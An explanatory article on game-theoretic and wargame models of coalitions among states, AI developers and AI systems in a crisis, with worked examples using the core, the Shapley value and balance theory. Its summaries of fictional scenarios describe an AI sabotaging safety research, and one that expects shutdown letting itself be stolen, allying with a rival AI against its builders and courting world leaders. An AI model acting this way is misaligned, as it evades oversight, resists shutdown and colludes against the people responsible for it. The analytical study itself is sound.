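# Alliances and conflicts among governments, AI developers and AI systems in crisis games

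## What is a multi-party AI crisis game, and what counts as an alliance in it?

A multi-party AI crisis game is a simplified model of a confrontation over advanced artificial intelligence. Several parties choose what to do, and each party's result depends on what the others choose. A party is any actor with aims of its own: a government, a developer (a company or state project that builds advanced AI) or an AI system. Researchers use these games to study who would side with whom, and whether the agreements would hold. The method comes from military wargaming and from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on each other. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) traces modern wargaming to two Prussian officers in the 1820s.

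*AI 2027*, a fictional month-by-month scenario, describes the kind of crisis these games represent. In September 2027, researchers at an American company, OpenBrain, find signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. Agent-4 does better on some safety research tasks when the researchers add noise to it, which suggests it may have been sabotaging the work. The evidence is circumstantial. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, but a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind and could take the lead if OpenBrain alone paused. In October, someone leaks the team's memo to the press. The US government, which fears both the company and the system, puts its own people on a committee to oversee OpenBrain, while European leaders, India, Israel, Russia and China demand a pause. American intelligence agencies already worry that a rogue AI might escape and ally with a foreign adversary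 for protection. Nobody is sure how to prevent that, and the government and OpenBrain have agreed only on an emergency shutdown system for data centers.

From here on, the example uses five players with generic names. State A and State B are rivals. Developer A works in State A and has the suspect system, while Developer B works in State B and is some weeks behind. The fifth player is the AI system, which may have aims of its own.

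A coalition is a set of parties that coordinate their actions, for one move or for the whole game. An alliance is a coalition meant to last, and it rests on promises about future actions. Sharing a goal does not make parties allies. State A and Developer A may both want to beat State B, for example, but each may race ahead without any agreement. In *AI 2027*, the White House has a plan to seize the data centers of trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. If OpenBrain promised the government a lasting veto over new systems in return, that would be an alliance. OpenBrain could later defect, which means breaking the agreement, openly or in secret, while the other side keeps it. When the parties divide into rival camps, each camp is a bloc.

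### What a game has to specify

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a game by its players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff function that gives every player a number for every combination of strategies. Designers of a crisis game have to specify all three, and each decision affects which alliances can appear.

The designer's choice of parties limits which alliances can form. Leaving out Developer B, assuming that State B controls it, rules out a deal between the two developers without their governments' knowledge. The parties' aims matter just as much, so a Developer A that cares only about finishing first will not pause for any safety finding. Resources affect what each party can offer an ally. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent has 10% of the world's computing power and American companies together have 70%, so a trailing American firm has much more to offer than DeepCent does.

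The designer also has to decide what the parties may do, what each one knows, and the order in which they move. State B cannot bargain over Developer A's safety finding if it does not know about the finding. If all the parties move at once, none of them can wait to see whether the others keep their promises before acting.

Finally, a game needs an adjudicator to decide what the moves bring about. This may be a person, a set of rules or a computer model. The NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* lists four methods: expert judgment, consensus among the players, calculation with the help of models, and fixed rules. The adjudicator can influence whether an alliance lasts. For the same moves by the players, a treaty will survive if the expert judging them believes that inspectors can spot a hidden data center, and fail if the expert doubts it. *Strategic insights from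 simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes *Intelligence Rising*, a game that leaves a good deal to such judgment. Two state teams and two company teams commit their moves simultaneously, some of them in secret, and a facilitator works out the results.

### Three kinds of game, and who plays them

In a mathematical model, the researcher represents the parties' aims as numbers and their possible actions as a short list, then derives what parties pursuing those aims would do. Researchers use these models to find exact conditions, such as how large a penalty must be before a promise is worth keeping. The parties cannot make a move that the researcher did not think of.

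In a tabletop exercise, a facilitated discussion game, people play roles through a developing scenario, and they haggle, misread each other and invent options. The UK Ministry of Defence gives an old example that concerns an alliance. In 1905 Major General Grierson ran a five-month wargame of a German attack on France. The Admiralty expected to ship the British army across the Channel in seven days, but in the game it took 34, and the Germans won before Britain and Belgium could organize a response. The game showed that Britain could not have kept its promise of help in time. British planners then reworked their mobilization and began joint planning with the Belgians. The game did not forecast the war, and NATO Allied Command Transformation warns that wargames are neither predictive nor reproducible. Natalia Zwarts and Ondrej Palicka, who work on wargames at the research institute RAND Europe,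 write in The Conversation that the exercises reveal how people might behave when systems come under stress.

In the third kind, AI agents, usually language models, play the roles. The main advantage is that researchers can repeat the game many times. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games, changed one rule at a time, and had each player write down its reasoning before it moved. Researchers could not do this with a group of officials. But Chupilkin does not claim that the results apply to states, and NATO's definition of a wargame excludes these games because it requires humans to make the decisions.

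AI can therefore enter a game in two ways. An AI party is a role that represents an AI system with its own aims, such as Agent-4. A model player is a language model that plays any role, whether or not that role is an AI party. For example, a retired diplomat can play the AI party, and a language model can play State B in a game with no AI party. If a model player cast as a government launches an attack, that is evidence of how the model plays governments, but little evidence of what an AI system would do on its own behalf.

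It also matters who plays each role. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six language models the same briefings and action menus that student groups had used in four crisis simulations, with roles ranging from China and Taiwan to Amazon and the Red Cross. The models picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. The second-round figures are roughly what random picks would have produced, since each menu had three to six options.

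### The prisoner's dilemma

The simplest model of the crisis has two parties, Developer A and Developer B, who each decide whether to pause or race. The payoffs below are a standard set, with A's payoff listed first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. A gets more by racing in both cases, and the same holds for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 from a joint pause. This game is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 and had two colleagues play a hundred times in a row. The story about prisoners and their sentences came from Albert Tucker, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, wanted to explain the game to an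 audience of psychologists.

The outcome in which both race is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party could do better by changing only its own choice. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random between their options. A game may have several equilibria, and an equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Suppose Developer A's safety finding convinces both companies that racing alone is dangerous, and the payoff for racing alone drops from 5 to 2. Racing together is still an equilibrium, but pausing together is now one too, because neither company gains by racing while the other pauses. Game theorists call this version a stag hunt. Much of the argument about AI races is about which of these two payoff tables is correct.

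### How the rules let alliances in or keep them out

Nash's theory of non-cooperative games assumes that each player acts alone, without communicating or collaborating with the others, so no alliance can exist. He contrasted this with cooperative games, where players may talk and form coalitions. Because an umpire enforces these coalitions, nobody can betray one. In both cases, the modeler decides before play starts whether alliances can be formed or broken.

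The standing cast falls somewhere between the two. State A has courts and police, so a contract between State A and Developer A can be close to binding, but no higher authority can enforce an agreement between State A and State B.

A binding contract can change the payoffs in the table so that both developers do better by pausing. If they sign an agreement to pause with a penalty of 3 for racing, then racing against a partner who pauses yields 5 − 3 = 2, which is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement. Racing against a partner who races yields 1 − 3 = −2, which is less than the 0 from pausing. Pausing is therefore the better choice whatever the other developer does. Any penalty above 2 has the same effect, as long as someone detects the breach and collects the penalty.

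Transfers of money, chips or access from one party to another can make a coalition possible between parties whose gains are unequal. Suppose a joint pause is worth 4 to State A but leaves State B worse off by 1. State B will refuse. If the rules let State A transfer 2 to State B, State A ends up with 2 and State B with 1, so both have a reason to sign. Nash did not think a theory should assume that transfers are possible. If they are, the modeler can include them as moves in the game.

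Messages are the hardest case. Game theorists call messages "cheap talk" when they don't directly affect payoffs and bind nobody. Cheap talk should make no difference in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, since racing has the higher payoff whatever anyone has promised. But *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) found that it did make a difference for four small language models in repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. When each player could send one sentence before every move, the share of rounds in which both cooperated rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. Some of this increase probably has little to do with bargaining. Without messages, two of the four models switched actions in more than 90% of rounds, even in a game where switching gained them nothing, and the messages largely stopped that.

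Chupilkin's results are weaker evidence that messages reduce conflict than they first appear to be. The players are larger models that choose in each period between attacking and doing nothing. The payoffs are ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, and any attack ends the game. War broke out in 65% of the games without communication and in 42.5% of those with public messages. The whole difference arose in the first period, when 51 of 80 games without messages ended in war, against 33 of 80 with them. Each message became visible to the other side only in the next period, so neither player had yet read anything from the other. Apparently the prospect of a channel, or just the mention of one in the instructions, changed the players' behavior.

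### With whom, and against whom

Two parties can either ally or stay separate. Three can divide in five ways: all together, all separate, or any two together without the third. For the standing cast of five, the number is 52. With three or more parties, each has to choose partners as well as decide whether to cooperate, and a coalition that is good for its members can be bad for someone else. For example, a pause that suits both developers may cause State A to lose its lead. Private messages also matter more, because two parties can use them to make plans that a third does not know about. When there are only two parties, a private message is no different from a public one.

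Adding a party does not by itself produce alliances. Chupilkin also ran the attack game with three players, but no player could choose a partner or a target. "Attack" meant attacking everyone, so no blocs could form. The share of games ending in war rose from 65% with two players to 81.3% with three, partly because a third player adds another chance for somebody to attack. Among the three models that had fought at all in the two-player game, wars rose from 52 games in 60 to 59 in 60, about what the extra chance alone would produce. The exception was Anthropic's Sonnet, which started no wars as one of two players but had wars in six of 20 games as one of three.

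*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) is a fictional variation on *AI 2027* in which OpenBrain has two close American competitors. As fiction, it is evidence only of what its writers find plausible. The two trailing companies merge to overtake the leader. Agent-4, an American AI that expects to be shut down, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and makes a deal with DeepCent's system, a Chinese AI. The two AIs then side with each other against the people who built them. Both deals are mergers, and the AIs merge explicitly so that neither can defect. A merger is not an alliance in the strict sense, because the members of an alliance stay separate and can leave.

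Agent-4's later offers are closer to that. It approaches the leaders of several dozen countries, concedes that they have reason not to trust it completely, and argues that they should trust the United States even less.

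## Which coalitions are stable?

The five standing parties can divide into coalitions in 52 ways, but in many of those arrangements some parties could do better by leaving their partners. Cooperative game theory is the study of which coalitions would hold and how their members would share the gains. It starts from what each possible coalition could achieve and leaves out individual moves and messages. Three parties are enough to show how this works: a leading developer L, a rival developer R and a government G.

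### The characteristic function and the core

A characteristic function assigns each coalition S a number, v(S), equal to the total its members can secure by working together. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern based their 1944 theory of games with many players on this function. Suppose the numbers for L, R and G are as follows:

| Coalition | Value |
|---|---|
| L, R or G alone | 0 |
| R and G | 40 |
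| L and R | 60 |
| L and G | 80 |
| All three | 100 |

L has the best system, and G can offer electricity, legal protection and contracts, so they are the most valuable pair. A coalition of all three does better still, because nobody has to spend anything on racing. In the model, the members of a coalition can divide its total value however they like, as if it were cash.

The core is the set of divisions of the joint gain that no group of members could improve on by leaving. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) traces the idea to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote of "final settlements" in 1881, and its game-theoretic form to a 1959 paper by Gillies. Suppose a deal gives 50 to L, 15 to R and 35 to G. L and R together get 65 and could get only 60 on their own. L and G get 85 and could get only 80, and R and G get 50 and could get only 40. No pair gains by leaving, and neither does any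 single party, so this division is in the core.

Many other divisions are in the core too. Since L and G can get 80 without R, R cannot keep more than 20 of the 100. By the same reasoning, G cannot keep more than 40, or L more than 60. Any division of the 100 within these limits is in the core, as long as nobody gets less than 0. Some of these divisions are harsh, such as 60 for L, 0 for R and 40 for G, which gives R no more than it would get alone.

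The core tests only open departures, because cooperative games rule out secret defection. Platt (2008), in *Spoilers, Blocking Coalitions, and the Core*, objects that the core's definition lets a group leave without regard for the parties left behind, even though those parties may have good reason to stop the group from forming.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a single way to divide a coalition's total gains, based on what each party contributes. A party's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the total when the parties join one at a time, taken over all possible orders (six for three parties).

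| Order of joining | L adds | R adds | G adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, R, G | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| L, G, R | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| R, L, G | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| R, G, L | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| G, L, R | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| G, R, L | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 43.3 | 23.3 | 33.3 |

Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a joint gain that has four properties. It shares out all of the gain, gives equal shares to parties that contribute equally, and gives nothing to a party that never contributes. When two games are added together, it also gives each party the sum of its shares in the separate games. Serrano calls the Shapley value a good answer to what the parties ought to get, and treats the core as a prediction of what they will accept.

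In this example L and G would reject the Shapley division because it gives them 76.7 between them, and they can get 80 without R. The Shapley average counts the 60 that R adds when it joins L before G does, but L has no reason to give R a share for that while G is available. Platt's point about the parties left behind applies to R, which would lose 23.3 if L and G left, while they would gain 3.3. R would therefore do better to give them 3.3 and keep 20, a division that is in the core.

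Whether the two ideas conflict depends on the payoffs. If the three together produced 105 instead of 100, the Shapley value would be 45 for L, 25 for R and 35 for G. L and G would then have no reason to leave, because their combined share would be 80, exactly what they could produce without R. *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (Shapley, 1965) showed that the value always lies in the core of a convex game, where a party adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one within it. The L, R, G game is not convex, because L adds 80 when it joins G but only 60 when it joins R and G together.

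Which coalitions are stable also depends on how the parties bargain. Serrano describes a procedure by Perry and Reny in which any party can propose a coalition at any time, and a coalition leaves as soon as all its members agree. If the core is not empty, the stable results of this procedure are the core divisions. In a procedure by Hart and Mas-Colell, a party drawn at random proposes a division to everyone, and if anyone refuses, the proposer may have to drop out with nothing. The result is the Shapley value. A crisis in which any two parties can phone each other and sign a deal looks more like Perry and Reny's procedure.

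### When no deal holds

If the three-way deal is worth 85 instead of 100 and everything else stays the same, the three still produce more together than any pair could, but no division of the 85 is stable. To keep every pair from leaving, L and R must get at least 60 between them, L and G at least 80, and R and G at least 40. These minimums add up to 180 and count each party twice, so the deal must be worth at least 90. At exactly 90, the only division that works gives 50 to L, 10 to R and 30 to G. Below 90 the core is empty, which means that for any division, some pair can do better by leaving.

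Suppose L, R and G split the 85 so that L gets 48, R gets 8 and G gets 29. L and G then leave and take 50 and 30. R, now alone with nothing, offers L 51 and keeps 9. That leaves G alone, so G offers R 11 and keeps 29. L is now alone, so it offers G 30 and keeps 50. This restores the earlier pact between L and G, and R can repeat its offer.

When the core is empty, the numbers are no basis for expecting the parties to stop at one deal rather than another. Serrano describes such a game as strongly unstable. The parties may still stop switching partners, because they run out of time or sign a contract with a penalty for leaving.

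Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, found the general condition for a core to exist with any number of parties. The full coalition must produce at least as much as the parties could under any division of their time among the coalitions open to them. If L, R and G each spend half their time in each of their two possible pairs, every pair produces half its value, which gives 30, 40 and 20, or 90 in all. In a vote where any two of three parties can take a prize worth 1, the same split produces 1.5, but the full coalition has only 1 to share, so the core is empty.

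### When a pact changes what outsiders can get

So far R has received 0 on its own, whatever L and G did. In a real crisis that is unlikely. If L and G agreed to slow down together, R could use the time to catch up. If they agreed to cut off R's supply of chips, R would be worse off than if they had no agreement. When forming a coalition changes the results of parties outside it, the effect is called an externality.

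A characteristic function cannot represent externalities, because it gives each coalition one value regardless of what outsiders do. *N‐person games in partition function form* (Thrall and Lucas, 1963) replaced it with a partition function, which assigns a value to a coalition S within a particular division P of all the parties. R alone can then have one value when L and G are separate and another when they have a pact.

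Suppose R alone gets 0 if everyone is separate and 30 if L and G have agreed to slow down. The other values stay as in the first table, with 100 for the three-way deal. R can keep at most 20 in that deal, since L and G could otherwise leave and take 80. Whether R will accept 20 depends on what it expects if it refuses. If R thinks the other two will split up and race, refusing is worth 0, and the core is the same as before. If R thinks they will keep their pact, refusing is worth 30. R then demands at least 30, but L and G will let it have at most 20, so the core is empty.

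The same payoffs therefore lead to opposite answers, depending only on what R expects. For this reason, *On the effects of a common-pool resource on cooperation among firms* (2016) derives two characteristic functions from each partition function, one for cautious parties and one for hopeful ones. If R is cautious, it expects the worst arrangement of outsiders, and its value is 0. If it is hopeful, it expects the best, and its value is 30. In *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (2026), parties attach probabilities to the possible arrangements. If R believes the pact will survive with probability p, it expects 30p from staying out, so a three-way deal is possible only if p is two thirds or less.

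L and G would like R to believe that their pact depends on R's signature. R has reason to doubt this, because if it refuses, L and G still get 80 by keeping the pact and nothing by dropping it. Economists know the problem from environmental treaties, where a country that stays out still benefits from the cuts its neighbors make, and it is central to models of treaties to slow AI development.

A threat to harm outsiders has limited effect in this example. Suppose a pact between L and G would leave R with −20 because they would embargo it. They still could not make R accept less than 0 in a three-way deal. If R got less than 0, L and G would have more than 100 between them, so either L would have more than 60 or G more than 40. R could then make a better offer to whichever had been less greedy. R is protected because it can bargain with each of them separately, and it would lose that protection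 if L and G negotiated as one.

When a game has more parties, more of the groups that could leave have to guess how the others will regroup. In a three-party game, only a party that leaves alone has to guess, because a departing pair leaves just one outsider. In a five-party game, a departing pair has to guess which of five ways the other three will regroup. Externalities also complicate the Shapley value. *The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games* (2013) shows that Shapley's four properties still lead to one division, but only after the researcher has chosen one of several ways to measure what a party adds.

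### When parties care who their partners are

Some gains from a coalition cannot be shared out. A state may refuse to let a rival's inspectors into its laboratories at any price, and a developer may want a particular partner because it trusts that partner's engineers. Greenberg and Dreze (1980), in *Hedonic Coalitions*, studied players whose satisfaction depends on both what they consume and which group they belong to. Later researchers simplified this into the hedonic game, in which each party ranks the coalitions it could belong to and cares about nothing else. Members do not pay each other, and there are no externalities, since each party is indifferent to how outsiders group themselves (Aziz and Savani, 2016, *Hedonic games*).

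Game theorists use several tests of stability. *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002) sets out those that concern a single party's move. An arrangement is Nash stable if no party would rather move, on its own, into another existing coalition or into isolation. It is individually stable if no party wants to move into isolation or into a coalition whose members would all accept it. It is core stable if no group of parties would all rather form a coalition of their own.

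Stability can depend on whether joining a coalition requires its members' consent. Suppose a government G wants to form a coalition with a developer L to supervise it, but L would rather be alone. No arrangement is Nash stable, because G would join L whenever they are apart, and L would leave whenever they are together. If G needs L's consent, they stay apart, which is both individually stable and core stable. The right stability test depends on whether G has the legal power to put its officials inside the company.

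Several parties may also gain by moving together even when none would gain by moving alone. Suppose State A is paired with Developer A, and State B with Developer B. Each developer's first choice is to pair with the other, and no party wants to be alone or in a group of three. The arrangement is Nash stable because any party that moved alone would end up by itself or in a group of three. It is not core stable, because the two developers would both gain by leaving to form their own pair. *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* (2018) shows that neither kind of stability implies the other, even under strict limits on the parties' preferences.

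Some hedonic games have no stable arrangement. *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (Woeginger, 2012) gives a three-player case that fits L, R and G. L most wants to partner with G, for its electricity and legal protection. G most wants to partner with R, since a weaker developer will accept closer supervision. R most wants to partner with L, for its technology. Each prefers either partner to being alone, and prefers being alone to a coalition of all three.

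No arrangement of L, G and R is stable. If L and G are together and R is alone, G leaves L for R, because G prefers R to L and R prefers any partner to none. L is now alone and wants a partner, and R prefers L to G, so R leaves G for L. G is now alone, and L prefers G to R, so L leaves R for G, which restores the original pair. A coalition of all three breaks up because any member would rather be alone, and if all three are separate, any two of them will pair up.

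Every switch in this cycle leaves both of the parties who make it better off, and none results from a mistake, a lie or a misunderstanding. Better intelligence or more trust would not stop the switching, but it would stop if changing partners brought a large enough loss or if the parties had a contract they could enforce.

Researchers have looked for conditions that rule out such cycles. In *Core in a Simple Coalition Formation Game*, Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez found that some conditions that look strong are not enough, including the condition that each party scores every other party and judges a coalition by the sum of its members' scores. Woeginger gives a counterexample with five parties around a table. Each gives its left-hand neighbor a score of 2, its right-hand neighbor 1 and the other two −4. Any group of three or more includes at least one party that scores another member at −4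 and would rather be alone. At best, the parties form two pairs and leave one party alone. That party can always draw away the neighbor on its right, who scores it at 2 and its current partner at 1.

Stability is guaranteed if all parties rank coalitions by the same measure. In a proof by Farrell and Scotchmer, which Woeginger reports, the top-ranked coalition forms first and none of its members wants to leave. The best coalition among the remaining parties forms next, and so on. For example, if L, R and G all judged coalitions by how safe the resulting AI system would be, their cycle could not arise.

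Fixed hostilities have a similar effect. Suppose each party's first priority is to avoid being grouped with an enemy, and its second is to be grouped with as many friends as possible. Woeginger cites a proof that a core stable arrangement then always exists and always contains a largest possible group with no enemies in it. If State A and State B are enemies and all other pairs in the standing cast are friends, one state ends up with both developers and the AI system, and the other is alone. Both versions are stable, and the theory doesn't predict which will occur.

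A researcher can check every way to divide five parties into coalitions, but ten parties can divide in 115,975 ways. Finding a stable arrangement is also a practical problem for the players. When Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested language models for *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, the models reached Nash stable groupings in 42% to 73% of games, depending on the prompt.

### Riker's size principle

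In 1962, the political scientist William Riker predicted that players would form coalitions just large enough to win, because each extra member would claim a share of the same fixed prize. He derived this size principle for zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other side's loss, and assumed that players are rational, have perfect information and can pay each other.

Suppose five groups have 40%, 26%, 25%, 5% and 4% of the world's AI computing power, and any coalition with more than half can dictate terms to the rest. The leader could form a majority with the second group (66%) or the third (65%), but the second and third could also form one together (51%). If partners divide the prize in proportion to what they bring, the second group gets 51% of it by joining the third and only 39% by joining the leader. The third gets 49% by joining the second and 38% by joining the leader. So the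 second and third combine and leave the leader out. Trailing companies also combine against a leader in the AI Futures Project's fictional scenario.

The prediction depends heavily on proportional sharing. Serrano calculates the Shapley value for a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties have 46 each, one has 5, and three have a single seat each. The party with 5 seats and the two with 46 each have a value of a third of the prize, because any two of these three can form a majority. The computing-power example has the same structure. If the top three groups bargain as equals, each expects half the prize with either partner, and the size principle no longer favors any of the three pairs. Eric Browne raised a related objection in 1971, that the principle often narrows the possibilities to a few coalitions without picking one.

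Hardin (1976), in *Hollow Victory*, also criticized the proof, arguing that it works only for a very restricted class of zero-sum games, and found that votes in the US House of Representatives overwhelmingly violate the principle. Shepsle (1974), in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions*, defended a weaker version, in which bargaining pushes winning coalitions toward the minimum size but cannot keep them there. According to Improta (2023), recent research on coalition governments disputes the older finding that minimal winning cabinets are more common and last longer than others. Crombez (1994), in *Minority Governments, Minimal Winning Coalitions and Surplus Majorities in Parliamentary Systems*, offers one reason why governments vary in this way. In his model, a government with more partners than it needs forms when the largest party is small or politically extreme, and a minimal winning coalition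 forms when that party is larger and more central.

In an AI crisis, the main question is whether the situation is zero-sum. A race for lasting military dominance may come close, but a shared danger of losing control of AI systems is not zero-sum, because an agreement that averts it benefits everyone and a party left outside can ruin the result for all. In the L, R, G game, the other two lose the chance of an extra 20 if they shut R out. Uncertainty also favors larger coalitions. Parties in a parliament can count seats, but nobody knows what share of computing power would be enough to win an AI crisis, so a cautious coalition would recruit more members than it expected to need.

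### Where the numbers would come from

All of these results except the hedonic ones start from a table of values, and the numbers for L, R and G are invented. To calculate a real value for the pact between L and G, somebody would have to estimate how quickly the two could build a more advanced system with their combined chips, staff and electricity, how likely they would be to lose control of it, and how R would respond. That person would then have to decide what each outcome was worth to L and to G.

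Ordinary data is little help in estimating the values in the table. Only one arrangement of the parties exists at a time, so most of the values are for arrangements that never occur. A company's share price, for example, reflects what investors expect from the existing arrangement and is little help in valuing a coalition that nobody has formed. The parties also know different things. L knows how good its unreleased system is, and G may know what R's government is planning. If L and G overestimate what they could achieve as a pair, they may leave a three-way deal that was better for both.

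Threats cause a more basic problem. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) defines v(S) as what a coalition can "assuredly win" whatever the others do. This works when carrying out a threat would do the threatener almost no harm, but Shapley warns that the values are too pessimistic when it would do a lot. For example, if G could seize L's data centers, L's assured value would be close to 0. But a seizure might set G's own AI program back by a year, so G would hesitate, and a realistic value for L would be higher.

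Shapley also points out that a coalition's value can be expressed as a single number only if its members measure their gains on the same scale and can transfer them freely. Two companies can come close to that with money. It is much less clear how many chips would compensate a state for a loss of military security, or what an AI system that wants to avoid being shut down would accept. When there is no common currency, theorists can introduce hypothetical exchange rates between the parties' gains. However, Serrano lists three main ways to extend the Shapley value to such cases, and none of them is the standard one.

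The information needed grows quickly with the number of parties. Five parties can form 31 coalitions, each of which needs a value. With externalities, each coalition needs a separate value for every way the outsiders could group themselves, for a total of 151 values.

Small errors can also reverse the answer. In the original table, raising the value of every pair by 12% is enough to empty the core. Or suppose the three-way deal brings 120 in ordinary gains but leaves a 2% chance of a catastrophe, which the parties count as a loss of 1,000. The deal is worth 120 − 20 = 100, and many ways of dividing it would be acceptable to every pair. If the chance of catastrophe is 3.5%, the deal is worth 85 and, if the pairs' values stay the same, some pair would reject it however it is divided. Experts' estimates of such risks differ by far more than 1.5 percentage points.

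## Why do alliances shift during a crisis?

Tables of coalition values describe a single moment, but during a crisis the parties' relations change while they are still choosing partners. A leaked safety finding may turn a government against its own developer, or a dangerous AI system may give two rival governments a common enemy. Several theories model these changes step by step, and the oldest starts with three parties who like or dislike each other.

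### Friends, enemies and tension

In the 1940s the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed that people feel tension when, for example, two of their friends are enemies, and that this tension pushes them to change one of the relationships. Cartwright and Harary extended the idea to groups of any size in *Structural Balance* (1956). They mark each relation as friendly (+) or hostile (−) and call a triangle of relations balanced if the product of its three signs is positive.

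| Relations in the triangle | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three friendships | + | Balanced |
| One friendship, two hostilities | + | Balanced: two friends share an enemy |
| Two friendships, one hostility | − | Tense: one party's two friends are enemies |
| Three hostilities | − | Tense: any two could join against the third |

A tense triangle becomes balanced when any one of its three relations switches between friendly and hostile. If State A is friendly with two developers who are hostile to each other, the developers can make peace or State A can turn against one of them. This is harder in a larger group, because each relation belongs to several triangles and balancing one triangle may unbalance another. Cartwright and Harary proved that when every party has a relation with every other, all the triangles are balanced only if everyone is friends or there are two camps, where each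 party has friends in its own camp and enemies in the other. *Structural balance in complex networks* (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026) points out that a balanced network therefore need not be peaceful.

In one example, the parties are the US, China and one developer in each country. Each state is friendly with its own developer and hostile to the other state and the other developer, but the two developers are on good terms. Two of the four triangles are tense. Each is made up of one state and both developers, and it is tense because the state's own developer is friendly with one the state distrusts. If the developers fell out, all four triangles would be balanced and the parties would form two national blocs.

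Relieving tension step by step does not always lead to balance. *Dynamics of Social Balance on Networks* (Antal, Krapivsky and Redner, 2005) simulates networks in which relations change one at a time and no change can increase the number of tense triangles. Such networks settle quickly, but some get stuck before they reach balance. Suppose nine parties form three mutually hostile groups of three. If two enemies from different groups made peace, they would relieve three tense triangles but create four new ones, so no single reconciliation reduces the total. Some theorists avoid this problem by treating three mutual enemies as balanced, which allows for more than two camps, as Kułakowski explains in *Some recent attempts to simulate the Heider balance problem*.

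An experiment provides evidence of the tension in individuals. The psychologist Jordan asked people to imagine themselves in 64 situations and rate how unpleasant each would be. In Cartwright and Harary's reanalysis, the average rating was 39 for balanced situations and 66 for unbalanced ones. Governments do not feel discomfort as people do, so the theory needs separate evidence from international relations.

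*Social Balance on Networks*, by the physicists Antal, Krapivsky and Redner, uses Europe before the First World War as an example. In the 1870s Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia belonged to one league. Russia drifted away after its war with Turkey in 1877 and because of Austria-Hungary's disputes in the Balkans. Germany and Austria-Hungary formed the Triple Alliance with Italy in 1882, and an agreement between Germany and Russia lapsed in 1890. By 1907 Russia, France and Britain had aligned on the opposing side. The paper comments that balance is a natural outcome but not necessarily a good one. This balance did not last, since Italy stayed neutral in 1914 and joined its allies' enemies a year later.

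Larger tests give mixed results. *Structural balance of alliance and rivalry networks in international relations* (2020) compared real networks of states with copies whose signs were shuffled. Balanced triangles were more common than expected by chance in 1816–1866 and 1942–2009, periods that exclude the years leading up to both world wars. But *Nonparametric Inference for Balance in Signed Networks* (2024) found strong evidence of balance in most five-year periods between 1910 and 1945. Vaccario and colleagues conclude that the results depend on how researchers measure balance and what they compare it with. Across all fields, they find the strongest evidence for the stability of single triangles and the weakest for balance in whole networks. The theory is therefore a better guide to which three-way relationships will last than to which blocs will form.

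### Landscape theory

Balance theory ignores how strong the parties are and how much they like or dislike each other. The political scientists Robert Axelrod and D. Scott Bennett included both in *A Landscape Theory of Aggregation* (1993). In their model, the relations stay fixed and the parties move between two camps.

Each party i has a size sᵢ, which represents its importance. Each pair has a propensity pᵢⱼ, which is positive if the two tend to cooperate and negative if they tend to clash. The distance dᵢⱼ is 0 if the two are in the same camp and 1 if they are in different camps. A party's frustration is the sum, over all the others, of size times propensity times distance:

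Fᵢ = Σ sⱼ pᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ

Being apart from a friend raises a party's frustration, and being apart from an enemy lowers it. Large friends and enemies matter more than small ones. The energy of the whole arrangement is the sum over all pairs, each counted once:

E = Σ sᵢ sⱼ pᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ

A party changes camps if the move lowers its own frustration. The energy changes by the party's size times the change in its frustration, so each such move also lowers the energy. Because the number of possible arrangements is finite, the moves must eventually stop. Parties can switch endlessly in hedonic games, but not here, because propensities are mutual and no party can pursue another that wants to avoid it.

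Axelrod and Bennett describe possible alliances as points on a landscape, where height represents energy. The parties move downhill until they reach the bottom of a valley, which may not be the lowest one.

### A worked case: two states and two developers

The invented numbers here give the US a size of 3, China 2, the US developer 2 and the Chinese developer 1.

| Pair | Product of sizes | Propensity | Energy if they are apart |
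|---|---|---|---|
| US and US developer | 6 | +1 | +6 |
| China and Chinese developer | 2 | +1 | +2 |
| US and China | 6 | −1 | −6 |
| US developer and Chinese developer | 2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| US and Chinese developer | 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| China and US developer | 4 | −0.5 | −2 |

Four parties can divide between two camps in eight ways, including the one that puts all four in the same camp. The energy of a division is the sum of the last-column values for every pair of parties in opposite camps. For the national blocs, the sum is −6 + 1 − 1.5 − 2 = −8.5, the lowest of the eight. In the right-hand column below, a shared threat has moved the propensity between the US and China from −1 to +1.

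| Division | Energy under rivalry | Energy under shared threat |
|---|---|---|
| National blocs | −8.5 | 3.5 |
| China alone | −6 | 6 |
| US alone | −1.5 | 10.5 |
| All four in one camp | 0 | 0 |
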